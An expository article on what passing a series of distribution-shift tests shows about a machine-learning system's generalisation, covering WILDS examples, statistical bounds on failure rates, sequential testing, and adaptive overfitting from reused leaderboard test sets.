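# Whether passing a series of distribution-shift tests shows that a learner generalises

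## What distribution-shift tests are and what a pass is taken to show

A distribution-shift test measures how well a machine-learning system performs on data that differ in some chosen way from its training data. Developers run these tests because people rarely use a system under the same conditions its training data came from. For example, a hospital buys a different scanner, an ecologist moves a camera to another forest, or a company starts selling its product in a new country. When a system does well on several of these tests, developers and evaluators often conclude that it has learned something general and will work in conditions nobody has tested.

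The standard procedure in machine learning does not include a distribution-shift test. A developer randomly divides labelled examples into training, validation and test data. The developer uses the training data to set the system's parameters and the validation data to make the remaining choices, such as when to stop training. The developer uses the test data only once, at the end, to estimate how often the finished system errs on examples it has not seen. That estimate depends on the assumption that all three parts, and the data the system will meet in use, are independent draws from one probability distribution, which is called the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption.

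Under that assumption the estimate is very good. If a system errs on 7% of 10,000 test examples, the standard error of that figure is about a quarter of a percentage point. But the estimate applies to only one distribution, and the error rate on another can be much higher. Suppose one image in a thousand has an unusual tint, and the system gets every such image wrong. These errors lower the test score by only a tenth of a percentage point, but where half the images have that tint, the system's error rate is at least 50%. A system may also learn a shortcut, a rule that predicts well in training because of a correlation that need not hold elsewhere. Test data from the same source contain the same correlation, so the shortcut scores as well there as it did in training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that plain training to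 minimise average error works well when the IID assumption holds but may fail severely when it does not.

### A tumour classifier and five hospitals

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a task in which a system has to decide whether small square patches from scanned slides of lymph-node tissue contain tumour. The tissue comes from people with breast cancer at five hospitals, which stain and scan it differently and see different patients. Koh and colleagues trained neural networks on about 302,000 patches from three of the hospitals, used a fourth to choose settings, and kept the fifth, whose slides looked least like the others, for the final test. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing scores 50%.

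Over ten training runs the networks averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

The 93.2% is the in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. It is generous because the held-out patches came from the same thirty slides as the training patches. The 84.9% is a little generous too, since the researchers stopped each training run where accuracy at the fourth hospital peaked. A good part of the drop to 70.3% at the fifth hospital came from the model's unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides, not from the slides being harder to read. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

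These figures are for particular networks and vary with how the networks are trained. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports 94.7% on the same dataset, using the same basic training method in a different set-up.

A domain is one data distribution, in this example the slides from one hospital. The learner is the trained system under test, including any adapting it does while in use. A shift test scores the learner on data whose distribution differs in a chosen way from that of the training data, and a suite is a set of shift tests that evaluators use together.

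A learner passes a shift test if its error is at or below a threshold that the evaluator fixed before running the test. With a threshold of 20%, a network with the average scores above passes at the fourth hospital (15.1% error) and fails at the fifth (29.7%). With a threshold of 30%, some of the ten networks would pass at the fifth hospital and others would fail, because their accuracies there had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The threshold has to be fixed in advance because the data don't determine the right one, and an evaluator who picks it after seeing the score can turn any result into a pass.

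The evaluator also has to say which error rate counts, such as the overall rate or the rate for the worst-performing group. On another WILDS dataset, where the task is to detect toxic online comments, the networks averaged 92.2% accuracy overall but 56.0% on the demographic group where they were least accurate.

### Kinds of shift

Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs *x* and labels *y* has changed. In the taxonomy of *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the probability of each label given the input, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then faces cartoons, where a drawing of a cat still has the label "cat". Prior-probability shift is a change in how common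 each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, as when doctors redefine a diagnosis.

People who build shift tests tend to describe them more concretely, by what they did to the data:

- They bring in new inputs, with features that the training data lacked. The fifth hospital's slides are an example.
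- They alter a correlation between a feature and the label. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green ink, colour is a strong guide to the label in training, and the correlation flips in the test. A learner that relied on colour now does badly.
- They alter the proportions of groups that were all present in training. A classifier of satellite images might see far more pictures of the Americas than of Africa, and then take a test on African images alone.
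- They corrupt the input, for instance by adding artificial fog to a photograph of a dog. The label stays "dog".

Ye and colleagues put numbers on the first two. Take the features *z* of an input that do not determine its label, such as the colour of the ink, and let *p* and *q* be the training and test distributions. Some values of *z* occur in only one of the two; call that set S. The rest occur in both; call that set T. Then

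diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(*p*(*z*)*q*(*z*)) Σ_y |*p*(*y* | *z*) − *q*(*y* | *z*)| d*z*

Diversity shift is half the sum of the probabilities that each distribution gives to features absent from the other. Correlation shift measures how much the link between feature and label differs between the two distributions, summed over the features they share, with little weight for features that are rare in either. Both lie between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues estimated them for existing datasets and found that one kind of shift dominated in most. In the hospital data, it was diversity shift.

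*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the usual measure of change in P(*y* | *x*) is ill-defined where training and test inputs do not overlap. This is a problem for new inputs that the other kinds of shift mostly avoid. If no training slide looks like the fifth hospital's slides, the training data cannot determine how to label them. The belief that tumour is still recognisable under a new stain comes from pathology.

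Outside the laboratory, shifts also occur together. A new hospital may use different stains and have older patients and a different mix of cancers. In the WILDS satellite data, a gap in accuracy between world regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years than the training images, so testing each shift separately would have missed it.

### Suites and series

The literature returns to a few suites again and again.

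- ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation photographs of the ImageNet object-recognition dataset.
- WILDS contains ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, across hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries, users, software repositories and so on.
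- DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, contains seven image datasets in several domains each, along with nine training algorithms and code that hides one domain at a time for testing.

A suite is a list of tests, and a series is the tests an evaluator runs, in order. It matters a great deal whether earlier results in a series influence what comes later. Suppose an evaluator chooses ten hospitals in advance, freezes the classifier and scores it at all ten. The result at the third hospital then affects neither the choice of the fourth nor the classifier tested there. But suppose the classifier fails at the third hospital, the developer adds artificial stain variation to the training images, and the retrained classifier passes there and at the fourth. The earlier failure helped to shape the learner that passed both tests. Even if the classifier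 stays the same, the evaluator might choose the next hospital because its stains resemble those that caused trouble. A learner that updates itself in use can also make later results depend on earlier ones, without anyone intending it.

In practice, researchers often make limited use of the test data when choosing a model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried a selection method that let a researcher consult the test domain only 20 times per algorithm, but they did not consider even that a valid way to benchmark. Repeated use of the same test data can lead to adaptive overfitting, where a test score is inflated because earlier scores on that data guided later choices.

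### Three claims that a pass may support

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) explain why shift tests are attractive: if a model has proved robust to the imaging conditions of different hospitals, its owners can deploy it in new ones with confidence. Hendrycks and Dietterich reason similarly about ImageNet-C. They expect improvement on it to indicate general gains in robustness because its corruptions are numerous and diverse. Both arguments infer from tested conditions to untested ones, and such an inference can stop at three different points.

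The same-shift claim is that the score would hold on fresh data from the shifted distribution that was tested. For the tumour classifier, the fresh data would be new slides from the fourth hospital.

The same-family claim is that the learner would pass on most other shifts from the population that the tests sample. It requires such a population, a real or assumed distribution from which both the test domains and future domains come. Researchers call this a meta-distribution, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that leave-one-domain-out cross-validation assumes one. If R_d is the learner's error in domain *d* and τ is the threshold, the claim is that R_d ≤ τ with high probability when *d* is drawn at random from the population.

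The beyond-family claim is that the learner would work in conditions outside that population. It cannot cover all such conditions because, as Yu and colleagues observe, no model can generalise to test data completely unlike its training data.

A good score may not establish even the same-shift claim. The fourth hospital contributed nearly 35,000 patches, but they came from ten slides, and patches from the same slide share a stain and a patient. They therefore provide much less evidence about the hospital's future slides than the same number of independent patches would.

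If the same-shift claim is true, the classifier would keep scoring about 85% at the fourth hospital for years. The same networks averaged 70.3% at the fifth. One bad result does not refute a claim about most hospitals, particularly when the researchers picked that hospital for its odd-looking slides. But if most hospitals in the region stain their tissue the way the fifth does, then with the threshold at 20%, the classifier fails at most of them, even though its score at the fourth is accurate. Koh and colleagues warn that evaluation at a single outside hospital might be insufficient.

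Suppose the same-family claim is also true, the population is all hospitals that currently prepare lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients, and the classifier passes at 95 in every 100 of them. The classifier may still fail if a manufacturer brings out a scanner that none of these hospitals owned, a clinic tries the classifier on tissue from another organ, or pathologists change the rule for what counts as tumour. Such failures wouldn't make the figure of 95 in 100 false, because it describes only a population in which none of these changes had happened.

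Much therefore depends on which cases someone counts as part of the population. Wiles and colleagues define this explicitly. In their framework, each image has attributes, such as its label and its hospital, and a shift changes only how often the attributes occur and which ones occur together. The process that turns a set of attributes into an image stays the same. The framework therefore covers a new hospital if the same process produces its slides, but not if the process has changed.

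### The case for testing far from the training data

A simple argument supports giving distant tests more weight than near ones. Suppose a developer wants a learner that can read a program's code and describe how the program would run. She trains it on most of a large collection of Python programs and tests it on a random sample of the rest, and it does well. It may have learned to follow what a program does, or it may have picked up the habits of the programmers who wrote them. Either would produce a high score, so she has almost no way to tell from the test which it learned.

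So she tests it on Java instead. A learner that knows only the habits of certain Python programmers should now do badly, while one that can follow a program's logic should still do reasonably well. A pass is evidence of the general skill to the extent that a learner with the skill is more likely to pass than one without it. If both would pass the Python test 95% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds that the learner has the skill. If they would pass the Java test 90% and 10% of the time respectively, a pass multiplies those odds by nine. These percentages are invented, and the argument depends only on the gap between them. She can also vary the earlier stages, perhaps training on Python and C++ and adding Lisp for validation, and keep other languages in reserve.

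The task limits how far a test should depart from the training data. If the developer only wanted descriptions of Python programs, a failure on Java is not a defect, and a better test would use Python programs that are very different in style and purpose from those in training. If she wanted descriptions of programs in general, the task includes Java, and a random sample of Python programs can't test that part of it.

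## How much a count of passes proves when the shifts are drawn at random

Ten passed shift tests are most informative when the developer froze the learner before testing began and the evaluator drew each test domain independently and at random from the population of shifts. The count of passes then bears directly on the same-family claim, because the tested and untested domains come from the same population.

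### The bound for a learner fixed in advance

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, define the domain error of a learner *h* as the probability that a new domain *D* from the population pushes its error above the threshold τ:

Er(*h*) = P(err_D(*h*) > τ)

A tumour classifier with a domain error of 0.05 fails at one hospital in twenty. Its average error across hospitals is a different measure, which can look acceptable even if the classifier is useless at some of them. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a learner that makes no mistakes in three quarters of domains and is always wrong in the rest. Its average error is 25%, which would meet a threshold of 30%.

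Let *g* be the learner's true domain error, or failure share. The learner passes one random domain with probability 1 − *g*, so it passes *n* independent domains in a row with probability (1 − *g*)^*n*. If *g* were 26%, it would pass ten in a row about 5% of the time, and less often if *g* were larger. Ten straight passes are therefore evidence against any failure share above 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but they do not rule out a smaller one. For other values of *n*, setting (1 − *g*)^*n* = 0.05 gives the bound *g* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

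| Straight passes | Largest failure share still open at 95% confidence | Chance that the next domain fails, by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

If a learner passes all *n* tests and *n* is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/*n*, so halving the bound takes about twice as many tests. Even one failure raises the bound considerably. It is 39% after one failure in ten tests, and getting it down to 5% takes 93 tests with one failure, compared with 59 with none.

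The 95% is a property of the procedure, not the probability that this particular learner is good. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 learners that each fail in 30% of domains. About 28 of them will pass ten tests in a row, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that each of those has a failure share of at most 26%. The procedure still meets its guarantee, since it let through fewer than 5% of the bad learners. But it can't establish what proportion of the learners that pass are bad, because that depends on how many of the learners tested were bad.

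The error an evaluator measures in a domain can also differ from the true error. If a classifier's true error at some hospital is 22% and the threshold is 20%, it will pass a test on 100 independent cases more than a third of the time, but will almost never pass one on 10,000. Small test sets therefore let a learner pass in some domains where its true error is above the threshold, and the bound above then applies to the share of domains where the learner would fail *a test of that size*. Larger test sets fix this problem but do not reduce the number of domains required.

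### Laplace's rule of succession

The last column of the table instead gives the probability that the learner will fail on the next domain. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of another success after *s* successes in *n* trials at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten straight passes that is 11/12, which leaves an 8.3% chance of failure.

The 8.3% is far below the 26% because the two figures measure different things. The 26% is the highest failure share that the tests don't rule out, while the 8.3% is an average over all failure shares, weighted by how plausible each is after the tests. The weighting needs a starting point, and Laplace used a uniform prior, which treats every failure share from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the first test. This has the same effect as having already seen one pass and one failure.

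The estimated chance of failure also depends on what the evaluator assumes before testing. If similar classifiers have often failed at new hospitals, she could reasonably start as though she had already seen two passes and two failures. After ten real passes, her estimate for the next hospital would be 2/14, or 14%. If she started from half a pass and half a failure, it would be 4.5%. The choice of starting point matters a lot with ten tests and very little with 299.

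Under the uniform prior, Laplace's rule also gives the probability that the next *m* domains all produce passes, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After ten passes, the chance of ten more in a row is 52%, and the chance of a hundred more is 10%. A company that wants to sell the classifier to a hundred hospitals after ten passes should therefore expect some failures.

### When the tests resemble each other

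The calculations above require independent draws. Suppose that the ten hospitals belong to two groups of five, that each group buys its stains and scanners centrally, and that the classifier either passes at every hospital in a group or fails at every one. Once it passes at one hospital, the other four passes in that group are certain. The ten tests then amount to two draws, so the bound on *g* comes from (1 − *g*)² = 0.05 and rises from 26% to 78%.

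Real dependence is usually weaker than that. In an intermediate case, each group has a 50% chance of determining the result for all five of its hospitals, and otherwise the five results are independent. The probability of five passes in a group is then ½(1 − *g*) + ½(1 − *g*)^5, and ten passes across the two groups do not rule out a failure share as high as 57%, so even this moderate dependence removes most of the value of the extra tests.

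The evaluator has to count the units that were drawn at random. If she drew two groups at random and then tested five hospitals in each, she has a random sample of two groups. The same problem arises with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five severities and so yields 75 scores. Seventy-five independent passes would lower the bound to 4%, but these scores are not independent, because a learner that copes with thick fog will nearly always cope with thin fog. Counting each corruption once would lower the bound only to 18%, even if the 15 corruptions were independent of one another, which several kinds of blur plainly are not.

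### Testing until satisfied

The bound also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of tests beforehand. Many people instead run a few tests, look at the results, and run more if they aren't yet convincing.

Suppose an evaluator wants to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the learner passes in at most 80% of domains. If she plans 14 tests, 14 straight passes are enough, because a learner with a pass rate of 80% achieves that only 4.4% of the time. But suppose she checks the results after every test and stops as soon as they would be significant if she had planned that number of tests. She can then also reject the hypothesis with one failure in 22 tests, or two in 30. If the learner's pass rate is exactly 80%, she has an 8.6% chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis by the thirtieth test. If she keeps testing indefinitely, she is certain to reject it eventually.

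Statisticians have long objected to researchers checking for significance as data come in and stopping once they find it. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace the objection to the 1940s and quote Francis Anscombe's name for the practice, "sampling to a foregone conclusion". They also cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. Because disapproval has had so little effect, they argue for methods that let researchers check their results as often as they like.

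Their method is to bet against the hypothesis. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each test, stakes part of it on a pass. The odds are those that would be fair at a pass rate of 80%, so each unit staked returns 1.25 units on a pass and nothing on a failure. If she always stakes half her wealth, then

- a pass multiplies her wealth by 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125;
- a failure multiplies it by 0.5.

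The expected multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 if the pass rate is exactly 80%, and less than 1 if the pass rate is lower. So she cannot expect to make money if the hypothesis is true. Her expected wealth is at most one unit whatever rule she uses to decide when to stop, by the optional stopping theorem, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) states for wealth of this kind.

A related result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance that the evaluator's wealth ever reaches a given level. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half. Likewise, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as her wealth reaches 20 units, even if she had not planned when to stop.

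If she bets half her wealth on each test, she has 19.0 units after 25 straight passes and 21.4 after 26, so she needs 26. Each failure halves her wealth, and it takes six more passes to recover the loss.

Being free to stop at any time raises the number of passes she needs here from 14 to 26. She could get back to 14 by staking everything each time, but then a single failure would leave her with nothing to bet. Half is the best stake if she suspects that the true pass rate is 90%, since the multipliers for a pass and a failure, 1.125 and 0.5, are the likelihood ratios 0.9/0.8 and 0.1/0.2. If the true rate is 83%, the hypothesis is still false, but staking half each time will shrink her wealth in the long run. She would have to bet smaller amounts to have a good chance of finding that out.

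Betting also does not require the results to be independent. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) assumes only that each result has the same expected value given all earlier results. The evaluator's one-sided bet requires only that, if the hypothesis is true, the chance of a pass on the next test is never above 80% given everything she has seen. She can use earlier results to choose the next hospital, as long as this condition still holds for the hospital she chooses.

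The betting method's guarantee doesn't hold for the two hospital groups. After one pass in a group the next pass is certain, so an evaluator who keeps betting within that group wins units without learning anything new. If all 26 tests come from one randomly drawn group, and the classifier passes every test in 80% of groups, she has an 80% chance of reaching 20 units. The method allows her to stop whenever she likes, but she still has to know how her tests depend on each other.

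### When the developer chooses the learner using the same domains

A count of passes is weaker evidence when the developer has used the same sampled domains to choose the learner. Suppose there are a thousand candidate classifiers, each of which passes at a different random half of all hospitals. Each has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten tests in a row, so on average about one of them will. A developer who picks that classifier can report a perfect record even though it fails at half of all hospitals.

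A simple correction is to add up the candidates' chances of passing. With *N* candidates, the probability that at least one candidate with a failure share above *g* passes all *n* tests is at most *N*(1 − *g*)^*n*. For a thousand candidates, 59 passes rule out only failure shares above about 15%, and ruling out those above 5% takes 194 passes.

Training a neural network means choosing from an effectively unlimited set of rules, so *N* is no help. Learning theory measures the richness of such a set by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. A set of rules shatters a group of data points if it can label them in every possible combination, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest group it can shatter. For example, rules that call every number above some cut-off positive have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but none can make the smaller of two numbers positive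 and the larger one negative.

Dwork and colleagues apply the same idea to whole domains. A set of rules shatters a collection of domains if, for every way of dividing the collection into two groups, some rule in the set has error below τ − α on every domain in the first group and above τ on every domain in the second. The margin α separates clear passes from failures. The domain shattering dimension, *d*, is the size of the largest collection the rules can shatter. If the domains are hospitals and *d* is 10, there are ten hospitals such that, for any five of them, some rule does well at those five and fails at the other five.

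Their main result concerns a developer who picks the rule with the smallest worst-case error over *n* sampled domains. If some rule in the set does well enough everywhere (its error is below τ by at least α and a small allowance for measurement), then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule's domain error is at most of the order of

(*d* log² *n* + log(1/δ)) / *n*

They also prove that no method can in general do better than the order of (*d* + log(1/δ))/*n*. The log(1/δ)/*n* term is the bound for a learner fixed in advance, which is about 3/*n* when δ is 0.05. The *d*/*n* term arises from using the sampled domains to choose the learner, and the number of domains required grows roughly in proportion to *d*. These formulas leave out constant factors, so nobody can use them to calculate how many hospitals to visit. The lower bound also applies to a slightly stricter threshold than the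 upper bound, and its proof sometimes adds a few artificial domains to the population.

Choosing the rule with the lowest worst-case error matters here. Dwork and colleagues compare a rule that errs 30% of the time in every domain with one that never errs in half the domains and errs 50% of the time in the other half. Ordinary training minimises average error, so it selects the second rule, whose average is 25%. With a threshold of 30%, that rule fails in half the domains.

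If the rules have VC dimension *v*, then *d* is at most of the order of *v* log(1/α), and it is that large for some sets of rules and domains. But if all domains are so alike that no rule's error changes much from one to another, *d* is at most 1, however rich the rules are. Between these extremes, *d* is generally hard to compute. The VC dimension of a large neural network tends to grow with its number of weights, so the bound based on *v* is too large to be useful to a developer with ten hospitals. The network may still generalise, because these are worst-case results and training doesn't pick the most misleading rule that fits.

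The margin can determine whether any finite number of domains is enough. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit, 2025) studies learners that may answer with a set of labels, and defines shattering of domains without a margin. It proves that linear rules on two or more input features can then shatter any number of domains, so no number of observed domains guarantees that every rule's record on them reflects its failure share in the population. This is consistent with Dwork, Hu and Shao's limit, *v* log(1/α), which grows without bound as α shrinks to zero. Tsibulsky and colleagues obtain a finite requirement by restricting the domains. If the inputs for each label follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose spread has the same shape in every domain, the number of domains needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of input features.

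A developer can avoid these difficulties by freezing the chosen learner and testing it on freshly drawn domains. The simple bound then applies again, however the developer arrived at the learner, and 59 new passes lower the bound on the failure share to 5%. Usually, though, the developer doesn't have 59 new domains to draw.

### More shortcuts, more environments

The results so far concern an abstract set of rules. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) analyses a concrete case in which the danger is that a learner relies on shortcuts. Each input in its model combines a few invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way everywhere, with *s* spurious features, whose relation to the label varies between training environments (the paper's term for domains). Each environment supplies unlimited data, so only the number of environments matters. In the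 test environments, the spurious features' relation to the label is reversed.

Training a classifier simply to minimise average error can provably fail badly when there are no more environments than spurious features. The proof uses hard cases in which any linear classifier that reaches a certain accuracy in all the training environments does no better than guessing in every test environment. That accuracy can be only slightly above 50%, so a classifier with an excellent record exceeds it.

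The likely reason is that a shortcut's *s* weights have to satisfy only one equation per environment for it to work in all of them. When there are fewer equations than weights, a solution normally exists, and plain training will find it if the spurious features are strong. Invariant risk minimisation, which is designed to look for features whose relation to the label is stable, has the same weakness, because some combination of spurious features can look perfectly stable when there are no more environments than spurious features.

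Chen and colleagues then give a method that needs a number of environments proportional only to the logarithm of *s*. In each round, the method takes a small batch of new environments and keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose spread, given the label, is the same in all of them. It always keeps the invariant features. A combination of spurious features that matches by chance in one batch is unlikely to match in the next, so each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious features. With 1,000 spurious features, the method needs about ten rounds, whereas plain training can fail with 1,000 environments. In a simulation with 3 invariant features, 32 spurious ones and between 3 and 15 training environments, the method had the best test accuracy of those they compared.

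Two developers with equally good records on the same 50 domains may therefore have very different prospects, depending on how they arrived at their learners. But the model is linear, and the logarithmic result assumes that the spread of the spurious features varies randomly between environments. Chen and colleagues describe these assumptions as fairly special.

Image researchers usually have far fewer than 50 domains. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment on PACS, Office-Home and Digits-DG, three image suites where training on three domains is standard. The experimenters trained networks on one, two and three domains, and on six made by blending the originals. The gap between training error and error on the unseen domain generally shrank as the number of training domains rose, though not clearly for photographs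 in PACS or clip art in Office-Home. But three domains is a very small sample, and even a learner fixed in advance that passed on three random domains could still fail in up to 63% of the population.

### Real suites are not random draws

Arjovsky notes in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) that generalising to a different distribution always requires some assumption about the task. A count of passes relies for its meaning on the assumption that the shifts are drawn at random, which probably fails more often than any other.

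Another assumption can sometimes replace random sampling. In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) assume that a new domain lies close to some mixture of the domains already observed. If a new hospital's cases are a mixture of cases from the tested hospitals, a frozen classifier's error there is the corresponding weighted average of its errors at those hospitals, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. This bound doesn't require a random sample of hospitals, but it does require knowing that the new hospital is such a mixture, and a new scanner would be enough to make that false.

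People assemble real test suites from the shifts they can get or the ones they think will be instructive. The fifth hospital in the WILDS tumour data was included because its slides looked unusual, which makes a failure more likely than at a random hospital. Choosing hospitals for convenience tends to make failure less likely, because a hospital that can supply thousands of digitised, labelled slides probably has newer equipment and more specialists than one that can't. ImageNet-C's creators chose its 15 corruptions themselves rather than drawing them from a larger population, so there is no population in which the passes could bound the share of failures.

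Suppose an evaluator draws hospitals at random, but only from the 70% that are willing to share data. If the classifier passes at 299 of them in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at no more than 1% of willing hospitals. It could fail at any share of the other 30%, so the upper bound for all hospitals is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01, or about 31%. Testing more willing hospitals can never bring that bound below 30%.

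In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) take well-funded hospitals with plenty of data as their source domains and a rural population with almost none as their target, and they assume nothing about how the two are related. They eliminate every rule that does badly on any source domain, then ask only that the learner do about as well on the rural population as the worst surviving rule. If the sources are informative, all the surviving rules do well there and the guarantee is useful. If the hospitals are all alike, however, a thousand of them eliminate no more rules than one. When the rural population differs from them, some surviving rules may do very badly on it, and the guarantee permits the learner to do just as badly.

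## What happens when the same tests are scored again and again

The same-shift claim, that a score would hold on fresh data from the same shifted distribution, is the most modest of the three. With a large test set, it is a safe claim about the first learner an evaluator scores. But developers usually score a learner, change something and score it again on the same data, sometimes for years. Even if only the evaluator sees the labels, developers learn a little about them from every score, and later learners can fit the test examples themselves. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen as easily on a shifted test set as on an ordinary one.

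### How scores leak information about hidden labels

Suppose the evaluator holds 10,000 patches from the fourth hospital in the tumour example, half of them with tumour. She keeps the labels secret and returns only an accuracy. (Treat the patches as independent for now, although real ones are not.)

The developer's first classifier does not depend on the test labels, so Hoeffding's inequality applies: the chance that its score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2ε²*n*), where *n* is the number of test examples. With 10,000 examples, the score is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence.

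Suppose the classifier scores 80.0%. The developer changes the training procedure, the new classifier scores 80.4%, and he keeps the change. The change may have improved the classifier, or it may merely have suited these 10,000 patches, and he can't tell which from a rise of 0.4 points. Either way, he builds the next classifier on top of it. After fifty rounds, the classifier contains many changes he kept partly because of which patches happened to be in the test set.

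The usual error bar no longer applies to that classifier. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a classifier chosen before the test set is drawn. For any such classifier, only a few possible test sets are badly misleading. But this developer used the test set's scores to choose his classifier, which can lead him to one of the few classifiers for which this test set is misleading. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes such work as a chain of analyses. Each would be reliable on a fresh sample, but loses its guarantee because it depends on the results of earlier analyses of the same sample. The paper's examples are everyday practices: tuning settings, deciding when to stop training, selecting features, and entering competitions that reuse one test set.

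If the developer had fixed 400 classifiers in advance, he could correct for repeated testing by adding up their chances of a misleading score, and all 400 scores would be within 2.2 points of the truth with 95% confidence. When he adapts to the scores, the correction has to count every classifier he might have submitted had the scores been different. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show how to count them. If all the feedback so far fits into *b* bits, it can lead to at most 2^*b* different next classifiers. Four hundred answers of "above half" or "below half" take 400 bits, and correcting for 2^400 possible classifiers widens the margin from 2.2 points to about 12.

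### Four hundred random answer sheets

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that exploits much of this room. A developer who knows nothing about tumours could adapt it to the 10,000 patches as follows.

1. He submits 400 answer sheets, each filled in by tossing a coin for every patch. Their scores scatter around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a point.
2. Whenever a sheet scores below 50%, he flips all its answers, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. After this the sheets average about 50.4%.
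3. For each patch, he takes the majority vote of the 400 sheets and submits the result.

On a typical patch, about 201.6 of the 400 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 10 votes. This small lead makes the majority right on about 56% of the patches. On fresh patches, where the sheets are still coin tosses, the majority is right 50% of the time. After only 401 submissions, the reported score is more than twelve standard errors too high.

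The vote inflates the score by roughly (1/π)√(*k*/*n*) for *k* sheets and *n* patches, so submitting 1,600 sheets would take the score to about 62%. If the developer instead reported the best single sheet, he would get about 51.5% from 400 sheets and 51.7% from 1,600. The vote inflates the score far more than picking the best of many independent attempts does, because it pools what the developer learned from every submission.

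Blum and Hardt's own version discards the sheets that score below half instead of flipping them, and they prove that the inflation in its score also grows as √(*k*/*n*). Their experiment had 12,000 labels, and the public leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The final sheet scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, much too fine to stop the attack.

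The same arithmetic determines how large a test set has to be. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) shows that, for a given accuracy, the test set needs to grow only as log *k* if the *k* questions are all fixed in advance. If the questions depend on earlier answers and the evaluator replies with plain averages, it has to grow in proportion to *k*. Adding random noise to each reply reduces this to about √*k*, because the noise hides the chance fluctuations that an attacker would exploit.

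### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release fewer scores. Their Ladder mechanism stores the developer's best score so far. If a new submission beats that record by more than a fixed step, the mechanism returns the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it returns the old record again. With a step of one point and a record of 80%, submissions that score 60% and 80.6% both get "80%", and one that scores 81.3% gets "81%".

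This leaves the developer with far fewer sheets to combine in the vote, because even with no minimum step, only six or seven of 400 random scores would set a record on average.

The general proof counts possible histories, as in the argument about bits. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so with a step of η the record can improve only about 1/η times. All the feedback from any number of submissions can therefore be reconstructed from a short list of when the record improved and to what value. Because the list is short, there are few possible classifiers to correct for. With a suitable step, the error in the reported record is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever strategy the developer uses.

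That guarantee requires a larger test set than people usually have. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) estimates that keeping the error to 0.01 would take about a million test examples, but says the Ladder may do better in practice than the proof implies. It also points out that a developer who opens a new account for every submission can run the original attack unhindered.

More sophisticated attacks need only one account. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), an attacker tracks which features caused jumps in the released score and keeps them. In one experiment, all ten features selected this way were related to the answers only by chance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents a modified majority vote that also defeats the Ladder, and finds that adding noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* mostly neutralises this attack. On 10,000 patches,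 that standard deviation is 3 percentage points, which would hide most of the improvements a developer makes in a single step.

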